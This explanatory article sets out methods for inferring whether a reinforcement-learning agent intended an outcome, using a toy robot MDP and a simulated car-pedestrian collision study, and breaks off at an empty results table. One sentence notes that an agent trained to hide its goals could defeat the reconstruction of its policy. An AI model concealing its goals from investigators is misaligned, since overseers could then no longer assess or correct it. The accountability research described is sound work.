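# Inferring a Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Goal from Its Behaviour, with Graded Evidence

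## What is inferred, and from what evidence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called the agent, to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to get larger rewards over time. Once the trained agent is acting on its own, people who see only the results may have reason to ask what it was trying to bring about. For example, if a car with a learned driving program hits a pedestrian, an investigator has to establish whether the program was steering toward the collision or merely failed to avoid it. Several methods start with a suspected outcome and report a number, instead of a yes or no, for how strongly the agent's choices suggest that it was pursuing that outcome.

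Researchers usually model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions the agent can take, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The state must include all the information the agent uses to decide, so that earlier states and actions don't matter once the current state is known.

A very small MDP is enough to work through the methods by hand. A robot starts at junction 1, where it can turn left to room A or right to junction 2. At junction 2 it can turn toward room B or room C. Each turn succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the robot the other way. A run ends when the robot enters a room. In the observed run, the robot turns right, then toward B, and arrives in B. The problem is to infer whether it was trying to get to B.

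A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions, here junction 1, right, junction 2, toward B, room B. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it also covers runs that never took place. A robot whose policy is "right at junction 1, toward B at junction 2" ends in B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, in C with probability 0.09, and in A with probability 0.10. The policy's reach probability for room B is 0.81.

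### How a reward becomes a policy

Some tasks come with an obvious reward. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, gives the example of chess, where the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. An agent trained with that reward played a great many games against itself and learned to beat the best human players and the best existing chess programs.

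Formally, the agent looks for the policy π that makes the expected sum of rewards as large as possible, with later rewards counting for less:

$$V_\pi(s) = E_\pi\left[r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \cdots\right]$$

In this expression $s$ is the starting state, $r_0$, $r_1$, $r_2$ and so on are the rewards for the agent's successive actions, $E_\pi$ is the average over the runs that policy π produces, and β is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Q-learning, a standard algorithm that Rawat and Rust set out, gets there with a table. The table has one entry $Q(s,a)$ for each action in each state, and after every step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

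$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the step's value after the agent takes it (the reward $r$ plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state $s'$) and the table's earlier estimate. The step size α sets how much of that difference is added to the estimate. The table settles on the right values only if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, including actions that look bad.

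Suppose the robot's reward is 1 for arriving in B and 0 for everything else. At junction 2 the entry for turning toward B settles at 0.9 and the entry for turning toward C at 0.1. At junction 1 the entry for turning right settles at 0.81β and the entry for turning left at 0.09β. At each junction the trained robot takes the action with the larger entry, so it turns right and then toward B.

The trained policy is two lines long, and neither line specifies a goal. "Toward B" is the observer's label for a turn of the wheels. Training would have produced the same two lines if the reward had been 1 for room B and 0.5 for room C.

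### Intention as the state an agent plans toward

Philosophers use "intention" to cover much more than these methods try to detect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three guises of intention: an intention for the future, the intention with which someone does something, and doing something intentionally. Philosophers disagree about how the three are related, and about whether intention is a mental state at all. One guise can also be present without another. Suppose a man whose job is to pump water into a house keeps pumping after he learns that the water is poisoned. On one common view, he poisons the inhabitants intentionally, although he neither intends nor desires their deaths.

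*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) defines intention narrowly, as the "state of the world" that the agent plans toward. In an MDP, this is represented by a target set, which contains the future states the observer suspects the agent of trying to reach. The robot's target set might contain only room B, or both rooms B and C. The car's contains every state that counts as a collision. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), the doctoral thesis that extends this work, explicitly leaves aside whether AI systems have consciousness or free will. The narrow definition requires only an agent that acts toward goals with limited resources.

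The emphasis on planning goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987), who treated intentions as elements of partial plans that organise what a person does over time and feed into further reasoning. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) turned part of this into logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. According to the summary in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991), the most persistent agent in this scheme keeps its goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that it never can.

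Rao and Georgeff treated intentions as separate from beliefs and goals, partly to handle side effects. Someone may intend to have a tooth filled, and believe that this always causes pain, without intending the pain. An agent that records its beliefs and intentions separately can represent the difference between expecting pain and intending it. An observer who sees only the trip to the dentist doesn't have access to those records.

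Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents kept records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe an architecture with a separate data structure for each, all of which can be queried. On each cycle, the program reads the queue of new events, lists its options, selects some and adds them to the intention structure. It then carries out any intended action that is due and deletes the intentions it has fulfilled or can no longer fulfil.

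The air-traffic system OASIS was built on this design and was on trial at Sydney airport, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. Its scheduling agent chose a landing sequence and kept to it until it believed either that all the aircraft had landed in that order or that the next one could not make its assigned time. The implemented systems stored each intention as a stack of related plans, so an investigator could find out what an agent intended by printing the stack.

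A learned policy contains nothing that corresponds to that stack. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy's parameters until its choices earn more reward, and any planning that results is implicit in those choices. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore examine the quality of the program's decisions instead of its internal records. If a policy does nearly as well as any policy could at reaching some state, they treat that as evidence of planning toward that state.

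### The designer's goal, the reward and the apparent goal

"The agent's goal" can refer to any of three things, and an observer who runs them together will misread the result of any measurement.

The designer's goal is what the people who built the agent wanted from it. The trained reward is the formula they wrote down, which only approximates that goal for most practical tasks. Rawat and Rust repeat an earlier paper's complaint that reinforcement learning gives no guidance on which reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The apparent goal is the one the trained agent's choices suggest, and it can differ from the reward as well. Suppose the robot's designer wants it to keep its battery charged, and so rewards it for reaching room B, where the charger is. If someone later moves the charger to C, the robot still heads for B, which matches its reward but not the designer's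 goal. If training stops before the entries for junction 2 have settled, the robot may turn toward C, and then its behaviour doesn't match its reward.

Cano Córdoba lists three reasons why an agent trained to reach a target may end up with a policy that is not the best for reaching it. Training may end too early. The agent may have had to balance several goals, giving up some success at one for another. Or the world it trained in may have differed from the one it acts in, for example in some of the probabilities, or because one is continuous and the other a simplified grid. In all three cases, he would still ascribe the intention to reach the target as long as the policy stays close to the best one. This is reasonable, but it means that the measured goal is always the apparent one, because evidence that the robot was heading for B does not establish that anyone rewarded it for reaching B,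 let alone that anyone wanted it there.

Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is a formal version of this inference in machine learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Economists already had a closely related method, dynamic discrete choice, which Rawat and Rust trace back to work of the 1970s and 1980s. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and finds a policy, whereas IRL starts from observed behaviour, assumes that it is optimal or nearly so, and looks for the reward function it maximises. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind, teaching machines by demonstration and finding out what a natural system is optimising. The first has had the larger applications. For example, Rawat and Rust describe a model of travellers' route preferences, with 360 million parameters, that engineers fitted to 110 million Google Maps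 trips and that improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. An observer of the robot has the second use in mind, but usually wants to test for a single suspected target rather than find a whole reward function. Both versions are difficult because many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal.

### What the observer has to work with

At minimum, an observer has a file of recorded trajectories. For the robot, that might be the single run that ended in B. This run shows what the robot did at two junctions on one occasion, but not whether it would do the same tomorrow. Nor does it show that turns go wrong one time in ten, which an observer could estimate only from many runs. Some records contain even less, such as the "trace" that Cano Córdoba and colleagues analyse, which lists states but not actions. From the list "junction 1, junction 2, room B", an observer could not tell whether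 the robot turned toward B or turned toward C and slipped.

An observer who can also test the agent in new situations can infer much more about its goal, because rival explanations of one run often predict different behaviour in another. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) uses such a test to define intention. An agent intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour once that outcome is guaranteed to occur whatever it does. The observer needs to know how the agent's behaviour changes, but not how it values anything. However, someone must be able to fix the outcome and run the agent again, which is rarely possible with the car and the street as they were on the day of the accident.

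An observer who has the policy itself can look up the agent's choice in any state, including states it has never visited. Cano Córdoba and colleagues require this access, because their calculation needs the agent's decisions as a table over the states of the MDP, at least for the states that matter. They say that an efficient way to extract such a table from a large neural network would still be needed, even though anyone who has the network can run it. If the agent chooses partly at random, the observer has to sample each decision often enough to estimate the probabilities.

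A model of the environment describes the world rather than the agent, and an observer may have one alongside any of the other kinds of access, or not at all. Without one, the agent's choices are hard to interpret. The robot's turn toward B is evidence of its goal because the other turn would probably have led somewhere else. If both ways out of junction 2 led to B, the same turn would not be evidence of its goal. Cano Córdoba and colleagues need a correct model that captures everything relevant to the case, and they concede that often none exists. They have some hope for realistic driving simulators and digital twins (detailed software copies of a physical system).

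Papers in this field often describe their methods as working from behaviour or observed choices, which tends to obscure how much else the observer must know or assume. Parr's (2024) lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior*, are more explicit than most. The observer watches an agent whose reward is unknown, may already know how actions change the world, and assumes that the agent acts nearly optimally. The usual form of IRL relies heavily on knowing how actions change the world. As Rawat and Rust explain, the algorithm proposes a reward, solves the MDP to find what an agent with that reward would do, compares the result with the record, and repeats. Solving the MDP requires the transition probabilities. Their survey also covers newer estimators that do not need an explicit model.

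Two of the three algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* take the entire policy as known. The third uses only a finite set of trajectories, which Ng and Russell called the more realistic case.

Even full access to an agent's policy does not reveal the agent's beliefs, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues consider an intrinsic limit of studying policies. An agent that intends an outcome must believe that its actions are a good way to achieve it, so this limit is part of why they claim only incomplete evidence of intention.

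### Why the answer comes in degrees

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start with a yes-or-no test. An agent with perfect knowledge of its world intends to reach a target set of states if, from every state, its policy gives the highest probability of reaching that set that any policy could. They relax this test because hardly any real agent would pass it. A driving program, for example, works from imprecise sensors, a partial view of the street and guesses about what other people will do, and one poor decision in one obscure state would rule out every intention it might have. They replace the test with the intention quotient, which places the agent's probability of reaching the target set on a scale from the lowest achievable to the highest.

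Evidence can also be weak for reasons unrelated to the agent's skill. If the agent could do little to change the outcome, even a perfect score is weak evidence. The record may also be short. Cano Córdoba points out that an agent acting at random might by chance behave just as an intentional one would, so he reports both how much evidence there is and how much confidence it deserves.

People want such a measure largely for accountability. Courts treat a premeditated act differently from a mistake, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues want a similar distinction between harm an agent causes intentionally, harm that results from negligent design, and accidents. They find it plausible that a manufacturer should be held to a stricter standard if its agents harm people intentionally than if they do so through negligence or bad luck. A low intention score for the collision is evidence against intent,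 but judging whether the engineers were careless requires separate evidence about how they built and tested the car. Cano Córdoba's method also doesn't cover who is responsible or who should pay.

People using a numerical score can also decide how much evidence is enough. Criminal courts commonly require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, while many civil courts accept the more likely account, and Cano Córdoba proposes setting the thresholds for his scores to match whichever standard applies. The robot's single run would be weak evidence under the criminal standard, because a robot that tossed a fair coin at each junction would make the same two turns one time in four.

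## Scoring a trajectory against the best and worst possible policies

From junction 1, the robot's policy reaches room B with probability 0.81. To judge whether that is high, Cano Córdoba and colleagues first compute the lowest and highest probabilities of reaching room B that any policy could achieve from the same state.

### Finding the best and worst policies for a target

The robot has four policies that fix one action per junction. Starting from junction 1, "right, toward B" reaches room B with probability 0.81, "right, toward C" and "left, toward B" with probability 0.09 each, and "left, toward C" with probability 0.01. The highest and lowest probabilities of reaching B are thus 0.81 and 0.01 from junction 1; from junction 2 they are 0.9 and 0.1. Policies that choose actions at random or remember earlier states don't widen these ranges. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021) explain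 in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* that one fixed action per state is enough to reach a target with the highest or lowest possible probability.

Listing every policy is practical when there are only four. In Cano Córdoba and colleagues' traffic model, the car has three actions and there are about 120,000 states, so the number of policies has about 57,000 digits. Probabilistic model checking is a family of techniques that take a model, such as an MDP, and a precisely stated property, and compute the property's highest and lowest probability across all policies without listing them. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of finding the highest probability with which a robot on a small grid can reach its goal without first entering a hazard.

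The most common algorithm is value iteration, which works backwards from the target set $T$. States in $T$ have the value 1 throughout, and all others start at 0. Each round recomputes the value of every state outside $T$ from the previous round's values:

$$x_{k+1}(s)=\max_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x_k(s')$$

Here $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. With B as the target, the first round gives junction 2 the value 0.9. The second round gives junction 1 the larger of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 (turning right) and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 (turning left). A third round changes nothing. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest reach probabilities, which are 0.1 for junction 2 and 0.01 for junction 1.

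The robot's map has no loops, so the procedure finishes. If an agent can return to a state, the values may approach the answer without ever reaching it, so the program needs a stopping rule. The standard rule is to stop when two successive rounds differ very little. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that this can leave the result arbitrarily far from the true value. Suppose each push at a stuck door succeeds one time in ten million, and the agent can keep pushing. It eventually gets through with probability 1, but the first round raises the value from 0 to only 0.0000001, so a program with a tolerance of one in a million stops there.

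Interval iteration avoids the problem by running the calculation twice, upward from 0 and downward from 1, until the two results nearly meet. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with a loop. In one state, the first action leads straight to the target, and the second leads with equal probability to the target, to a dead end or back to the same state. For the lowest probability of reaching the target, the upward values are 0, 1/3, 4/9 and 13/27, and the downward values are 1, 2/3, 5/9 and 14/27. After three rounds, the true answer, 1/2, lies in a gap of 1/27. The dead end leads only to itself and would keep the value 1 forever in the downward run, so the algorithm has to deal with such traps first. Errors in these values would carry over into the agent's score. If the figure for the best policy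 is too low, the agent looks closer to the best than it is.

Linear programming gives exact answers, but according to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), it often performs worse than other approaches once a system has more than a few thousand states. Cano Córdoba and colleagues used a tool based on the model checker Storm and introduced in *TEMPEST* (2021). Queries on their traffic model generally took less than a second.

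The technical report *J-P* (2024) defines reach probability as the expected reward of an agent that receives 1 on reaching the target and nothing afterwards. The best policy for a target, which has the highest reach probability, is therefore the one that perfect training would produce if reaching that target were the only thing rewarded and delay were not penalised. An agent that takes longer but always arrives gets the same score as one that goes directly.

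### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

For a given target set, let $P_\pi(s)$ be the agent's reach probability from state $s$, and $P_{\min}(s)$ and $P_{\max}(s)$ the lowest and highest achievable. The intention quotient ρ and the scope of agency σ at that state are

$$\rho(s)=\frac{P_\pi(s)-P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)},\qquad \sigma(s)=P_{\max}(s)-P_{\min}(s)$$

At junction 1, with room C as the target, the robot's reach probability is 0.09, so its quotient is (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.81 − 0.01) = 0.1. The quotient is low, even though turning right at junction 1 is the best first move for reaching C, because it covers everything the policy would do from that state on, and this policy turns toward B at junction 2.

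For a trajectory τ with states $s_1,\dots,s_n$, Cano Córdoba and colleagues take the plain average of the scopes and a weighted average of the quotients, with the scopes as weights:

$$\sigma(\tau)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma(s_i),\qquad \rho(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)\,\rho(s_i)}{\sum_i \sigma(s_i)}$$

The second formula is simpler than it looks. The scope is also the denominator of the quotient, so multiplying the two leaves only the numerator:

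$$\rho(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i \left[P_\pi(s_i)-P_{\min}(s_i)\right]}{\sum_i \left[P_{\max}(s_i)-P_{\min}(s_i)\right]}$$

An investigator can therefore add up how far the agent was above the worst policy, add up how far the best policy was above the worst, and divide the first sum by the second. This shorter form also handles states where no choice matters. The quotient for such a state alone would be 0 divided by 0, but the state adds nothing to either sum.

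The weights reduce the influence of decisions made when the agent could no longer change the outcome much. Suppose a car drives at a pedestrian and brakes only at the last moment, when braking can hardly help. Its quotients at three successive states are 1, 1 and 0, and the scopes are 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1. The plain average of the quotients is 0.67, and the average weighted by scope is 0.94. Cano Córdoba describes a similar case in his thesis and considers the late change "too little and too late" to exonerate the agent.

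The thesis extends both averages from trajectories to any set of states, such as all states within some distance of the target. An observer could then study how a car behaves near walls without modelling everywhere else it might drive.

### The robot's scores

The observed policy is "right, toward B". The table shows its score for each of four possible targets, averaged over the two junctions. In cells with two numbers, the first is for junction 1.

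| Target | Agent | Lowest | Highest | Quotient | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.81, 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.09, 0.1 | 0.01, 0.1 | 0.81, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| B or C | 0.9, 1 | 0.1, 1 | 0.9, 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 0.9, 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

For room C, the sums are 0.08 + 0 for the robot and 0.8 + 0.8 for the best policy, which gives 0.08 / 1.6 = 0.05. For "B or C", the robot made the best choice at junction 1, but at junction 2 it would end up in one of the two rooms whatever it chose, so the scope there is 0 and the average falls to 0.4.

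These figures leave out the last state of the trajectory, room B. Cano Córdoba and colleagues define the trajectory as ending inside the target set, and they average the scope over all its states. Once the robot is in B, no policy can change whether it gets there, so the scope is 0. Counting that state lowers the average scope for B from 0.8 to 1.6 / 3 = 0.53, although the robot's behaviour is the same. The quotient stays at 1. The effect on the average is large here because the run is so short, and in a run of a hundred states one extra zero would hardly matter.

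The scores also depend on how often the robot's position is recorded. Suppose the log also contains a position halfway along the corridor from junction 1 to junction 2. The robot has no choice there, but its reach probabilities are the same as at junction 2, so junction 2 in effect counts twice. The quotient for C drops from 0.05 to 0.03, and the scope for "B or C" drops from 0.4 to 0.27. Counting only the points where the agent has a choice would avoid this, but would depart from the published definition.

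### What a robot scores by chance

The policy that is worst at reaching the target scores a quotient of 0, and in practice that policy works against the target. An agent that is indifferent to the target usually scores higher. For example, a robot that tosses a fair coin at each junction reaches B with probability 0.25 from junction 1 and 0.5 from junction 2, so its quotient for B is (0.24 + 0.4) / 1.6 = 0.40.

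| Policy | Reach B from junction 1 | Reach B from junction 2 | Quotient for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, toward B | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left, toward B | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Fair coin at both | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Right, toward C | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Left, toward C | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0 |

All five policies can produce the list of states "junction 1, junction 2, room B". The robot that turned toward C and slipped into B gets only 0.05, even though B is the suspected target. The method separates an outcome the policy favoured from one the robot reached by bad luck, as an accident investigator would want.

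The chance level differs from target to target. The coin-tossing robot scores 0.5 for "B or C", but the chance level can be much higher in other layouts. In a corridor with ten reliable doors, nine of which open into the target room, the best policy always reaches the room and the worst never does, so the scope is 1. An agent that picks a door at random reaches the room nine times in ten, so its quotient is 0.9. By both measures this is strong evidence of intention, even though the agent chose at random. The scope depends on the gap between the best and worst policies and does not reflect how easy it is to do well by accident. The formulas in Cano Córdoba's thesis do not correct for this. As a rough check, an investigator can compute the quotient of a random policy over the same states and report it next to the agent's.

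### Thresholds and the "not enough evidence" verdict

Cano Córdoba and colleagues turn the two numbers into a verdict by setting a lower and an upper threshold on the quotient and one threshold on the scope. In their study of a car that hits a pedestrian, these are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5. If the average scope is at least 0.5, a quotient of 0.75 or more counts as evidence of intentional behaviour, and a quotient of 0.25 or less counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Otherwise, they conclude that there is not enough evidence. The thesis calls these values "reasonable arbitrary choices" and recommends that everyone with a stake in the result agree on them beforehand.

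With these thresholds, the robot shows evidence of intending B and of not intending C. There is not enough evidence for "B or C", because that target's scope is only 0.4. This is awkward, because anyone who accepts that the robot was heading for B would presumably accept that it was heading for B or C. The problem comes from judging each target by its own scope.

"Not enough evidence" covers two different situations. In one, the agent had little influence on the outcome, and observing it in cases where it had more may settle the question. In the other, the agent had plenty of influence and its quotient falls between the thresholds, as with the coin-tossing robot's 0.40 at a scope of 0.8. More data may only confirm that middling score. Cano Córdoba expects negligent and reckless agents to score in this range, because they neither seek the harm nor try to prevent it. Such a score would itself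 be a finding in an accountability process, so the two situations should have separate names.

In the 2023 paper, Cano Córdoba and colleagues also allowed a single state to be judged by its quotient alone. The thesis rightly drops this rule, which would have counted a quotient of 1 as evidence of intention even at a state with a scope of 0.01.

The thesis adds a test for commitment, in the spirit of Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals. An agent is committed to a target if, from some point in the trajectory onward, its quotient stays above a threshold whenever the outcome is still open. "Open" means that the highest reach probability is not close to 0 and the lowest is not close to 1. The agent may therefore give up on a target that has become nearly impossible and may relax once success is nearly certain. As written, the test is too easy to pass, because the starting point can be the last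 state of the trajectory, where the outcome is no longer open and the condition holds automatically. In the observed run, the robot would count as committed to both B and C. The definition needs a further requirement, such as that the outcome was still open at the starting point.

### Choosing the reference policies

So far the comparison has included every policy the robot could have followed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let the analyst restrict it to a set of reference policies and take the highest and lowest reach probabilities within that set. In the traffic study they exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because a car that never moves hits nobody but is not a fair standard for judging a driver.

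The choice of comparison policies can matter more than anything the agent did. Suppose that, among ordinary ways of driving down a street, the probability of a collision ranges from 0.02 to 0.10, and the car under investigation has a probability of 0.03. Its quotient for a collision is 0.01 / 0.08 = 0.125. If the analyst adds a car that stays parked, the lowest probability becomes 0 and the quotient rises to 0.3. If the analyst then adds a policy of chasing pedestrians, which causes a collision with probability 0.9, the quotient falls to 0.03. The scope, originally 0.08, is now 0.9, which is enough to pass the threshold. Adding these policies changes the verdict from "not enough evidence" to "evidence of non-intentional behaviour", even though the car's behaviour is the same.

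Restrictions can also remove evidence. If the robot has orders to stay out of room A, the analyst might keep only policies that turn right at junction 1. The quotient for B remains 1, with an average scope of 0.76. But for "B or C", all the remaining policies do equally well, so the scope is 0 at both junctions and there is no quotient. Turning right no longer counts as evidence because no reference policy turns left.

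The reference set must include the agent's own policy, as Cano Córdoba specifies in the thesis. Otherwise the score can fall outside the scale. For example, if the set contains only right-turning policies, a robot that turns left and then toward C has a quotient for B of (0.01 − 0.09) / 0.72 = −0.11 at junction 1.

Some restrictions are easy to compute. To rule out an action in certain states, the analyst deletes it from those states in the MDP and runs value iteration as before. A condition on the policy as a whole, such as requiring the car to reach its destination in 95 per cent of runs, takes more work. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe multi-objective model checking, which finds policies that satisfy several such conditions at once, though these policies may need a memory of earlier events.

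### Targets to be avoided

Often we suspect an agent of trying to prevent something. The probability of avoiding a target is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so the best policy for avoiding it is the worst for reaching it. Cano Córdoba proves that the scope of agency is the same in both cases and that the quotient for avoiding a target is 1 minus the quotient for reaching it. The robot's quotient for avoiding C is therefore 0.95. Every run ends in one of the three rooms, so avoiding A is the same as reaching "B or C", with a quotient of 1 and a scope of 0.4.

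With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75, "evidence of non-intentional behaviour" toward a collision is the same verdict as "evidence of intentional behaviour" toward avoiding one. An agent has to avoid collisions rather well to receive the first label, so an indifferent agent may not receive it, even though the label sounds like it describes a mere absence of intent.

### What the quotient does not measure

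The probability that an agent intended an outcome depends on how common such intentions are among agents of its kind, and on how likely agents without the intention are to behave in the same way. The quotient uses neither, so a quotient of 0.95 does not mean a 95 per cent probability of intent. The scope describes how much the agent could influence the outcome. Cano Córdoba calls it a confidence level, but it is not one in the statistical sense, because it would be the same whether the policy were known perfectly or only guessed.

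An agent can have a high quotient without having the intention at all. Cano Córdoba imagines a car whose camera mistakes the number 30 on speed signs for 80. In every 30 km/h zone it accelerates to 80, so it scores as an intentional speeder there, even though its internal records would show it trying to keep to the limit. He accepts this result because, for other road users, the fault is systematic and equivalent to deliberate speeding.

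The quotient is also computed separately for each target. The robot scores 1 for B and 1 for "B or C", and the method does not determine which it was after. Scores for different rooms need not add up to 1, and any number of targets can pass the upper threshold together. If the floor of room B always squeaks when the robot enters, "making the floor squeak" gets the same quotient and scope as "reaching B". An agent may also have several, possibly conflicting, intentions, a case Cano Córdoba leaves to future work.

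### What the method needs, and possible substitutes

The analyst has to supply a target set, a trajectory, a set of reference policies, a correct model of the environment and the agent's policy. The last two are the hardest to obtain.

Small errors in the model may matter little. If the robot's turns actually fail two times in ten instead of one, its quotient for B is still 1, its quotient for C rises from 0.05 to 0.10, and the scope for both falls from 0.8 to 0.6. An error about which door leads where is far worse. If the model has rooms B and C swapped, the quotient for B drops from 1 to 0.05. The model must also include other people, whom Cano Córdoba and colleagues treat as part of the environment. They argue that it doesn't matter to the agent whether a pedestrian follows a sophisticated plan or moves at random, as long as the model has the right probabilities.

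For models too large to solve exactly, they suggest statistical model checking, which estimates probabilities from simulated runs. It takes less computation but is less precise. Estimating the robot's reach probability of 0.81 to within 0.01, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 5,900 runs. Such an error matters more when the scope is small, because the scope is the denominator of the quotient. An error of 0.01 in the agent's reach probability shifts the quotient by about 0.01 at a scope of 0.8, but by 0.2 at a scope of 0.05. Simulating the agent gives only its own reach probability, so finding the highest and lowest still requires a search through the reference policies.

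The policy can be more complicated than the robot's. If it has a limited memory, such as remembering which of five modes it is in, the agent's reach probability takes about five times as much computation, while the highest and lowest take the same amount as before. If the observer has no access to the policy, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest reconstructing it from recorded behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning or, in the thesis, by imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy demonstrated behaviour. The thesis cautions that the reconstruction must be accurate before anyone uses it to assign responsibility, and that an agent trained to hide its goals might cause the reconstruction to be wrong.

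## Adding evidence from altered scenarios

A verdict of "not enough evidence" may be due to the circumstances of the episode. Suppose the floor was wet during the robot's run, so that each turn succeeded with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9. A robot with the policy "right, toward B" still has a quotient of 1 for room B. But from junction 1 the best policy now reaches B with probability 0.36 and the worst with probability 0.16. The scope is 0.2 at both junctions, well below the threshold of 0.5.

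In such cases, Cano Córdoba and colleagues change the circumstances, score the same policy again and average the results. On a dry floor the robot's scope is 0.8. If its policy there is also "right, toward B", the two episodes together have a quotient of 1 and an average scope of 0.5, which is just enough to find intent. The investigator has the robot's policy, so the robot doesn't have to run again.

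### Generating scenarios

The investigator first scores the original trajectory and stops if that gives a verdict. Otherwise, the investigator generates a fixed number of altered scenarios, scores the policy along each, and averages these scores with those of the original. If there is still no verdict, the investigator keeps adding batches of the same size until the averages give one or the number of scenarios reaches a preset limit.

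The average scope is the plain average over all the trajectories. Cano Córdoba and colleagues are less clear about the quotient, calling it only an average for the set. The scope-weighted average from Cano Córdoba's thesis would give more weight to scenarios in which the agent had more influence.

The scenarios can come from three sources. The first is a human expert, who can ask, as experts often do in accident inquiries, what would have happened if the car had driven more slowly, the pedestrian had been visible earlier, or the road had been drier. The expert then has to turn each question into a trajectory in the model, which is a lot of work. The first of these questions changes the car's conduct, while the other two change only its surroundings.

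The second way is to vary chosen state variables automatically. Write each state of the original trajectory as $(u_i, v)$, where $u_i$ contains what changed during the episode, such as positions and speeds, and $v$ contains what stayed fixed, such as the condition of the road. An altered scenario keeps the $u_i$ and replaces $v$:

$$(u_1,v'),\,(u_2,v'),\,\dots,\,(u_n,v')\qquad\text{with } |v_j-v'_j|<\varepsilon_j \text{ for every variable } j$$

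The analyst chooses the ranges $\varepsilon_j$, and a variable with a range of zero stays unchanged. (The thesis calls the variables in $u$ "integral" and those in $v$ "peripheral"; the 2023 paper reverses these labels.) The new trajectory must end in the target set and must be possible, meaning that at each step some action leads to the next state with a probability above zero. The analyst then samples from the trajectories that meet both conditions, and may favour those with a high scope.

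The third way needs a measure of distance between states. Any possible trajectory counts as an altered scenario if each of its states is close enough to the corresponding state in the original. If the model has no natural distance, the analyst can use a bisimulation distance, which treats two states as close when actions have similar effects in both. This approach needs the least expert knowledge, but such distances take a lot of computation, and explaining to a court why two states count as similar is hard.

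None of these methods guarantees the outcome in advance, which is the change that *The Reasons that Agents Act* uses to test for intention.

### The pedestrian collision

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the procedure on a simulated street 60 metres long, where a car hits a pedestrian near a crosswalk. A parked truck blocks the car's view, and part of the road is slippery. The model has about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. The car moves at up to 5 metres per second and can brake, accelerate or coast. On a dry road, braking or accelerating changes its speed by 1 or 2 metres per second, at random. On the slippery stretch, either may have no effect. The pedestrian also moves at random, by at most a metre per step, but tends to use the crosswalk and stay out of the car's way.

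The collision formula in both the paper and the thesis covers any state in which the car and the pedestrian are within 5 metres of each other along the street *or* across it. This would include a pedestrian 40 metres ahead on the same side of the road, so "or" is presumably a mistake for "and".

With the thresholds of 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5, the original episode gives no verdict. The quotient is 0.73, slightly too low for a finding of intent. The scope is only 0.18, because even the best driver could do little on a slippery road with a hidden pedestrian.

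Cano Córdoba and colleagues then generated scenarios by varying the surroundings, five at a time, drawing each value uniformly from a range:

| Variable | Original | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of slippery stretch (m) | 20 | 10 to 30 |
| End of slippery stretch (m) | 45 | 35 to 55 |
| Slipperiness (1 = dry) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's disregard for the car (0 = fully cautious) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
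| Truck blocking the view | yes | yes or no |

They repeated the whole analysis five times. The averages below include the original episode.

| Scenarios | Quotient | Scope | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 |

With 21 scenarios, both averages reach their thresholds, and the verdict is that there is evidence the agent intended to hit the pedestrian. The quotient had already passed 0.75 after the first batch, so the later batches were needed only to raise the scope.

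The verdict is correct, because the researchers wrote this policy by hand to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose. They compared it with two other policies, a reckless driver that ignores where the pedestrian is and a cautious driver.

| Policy | Scenarios used | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
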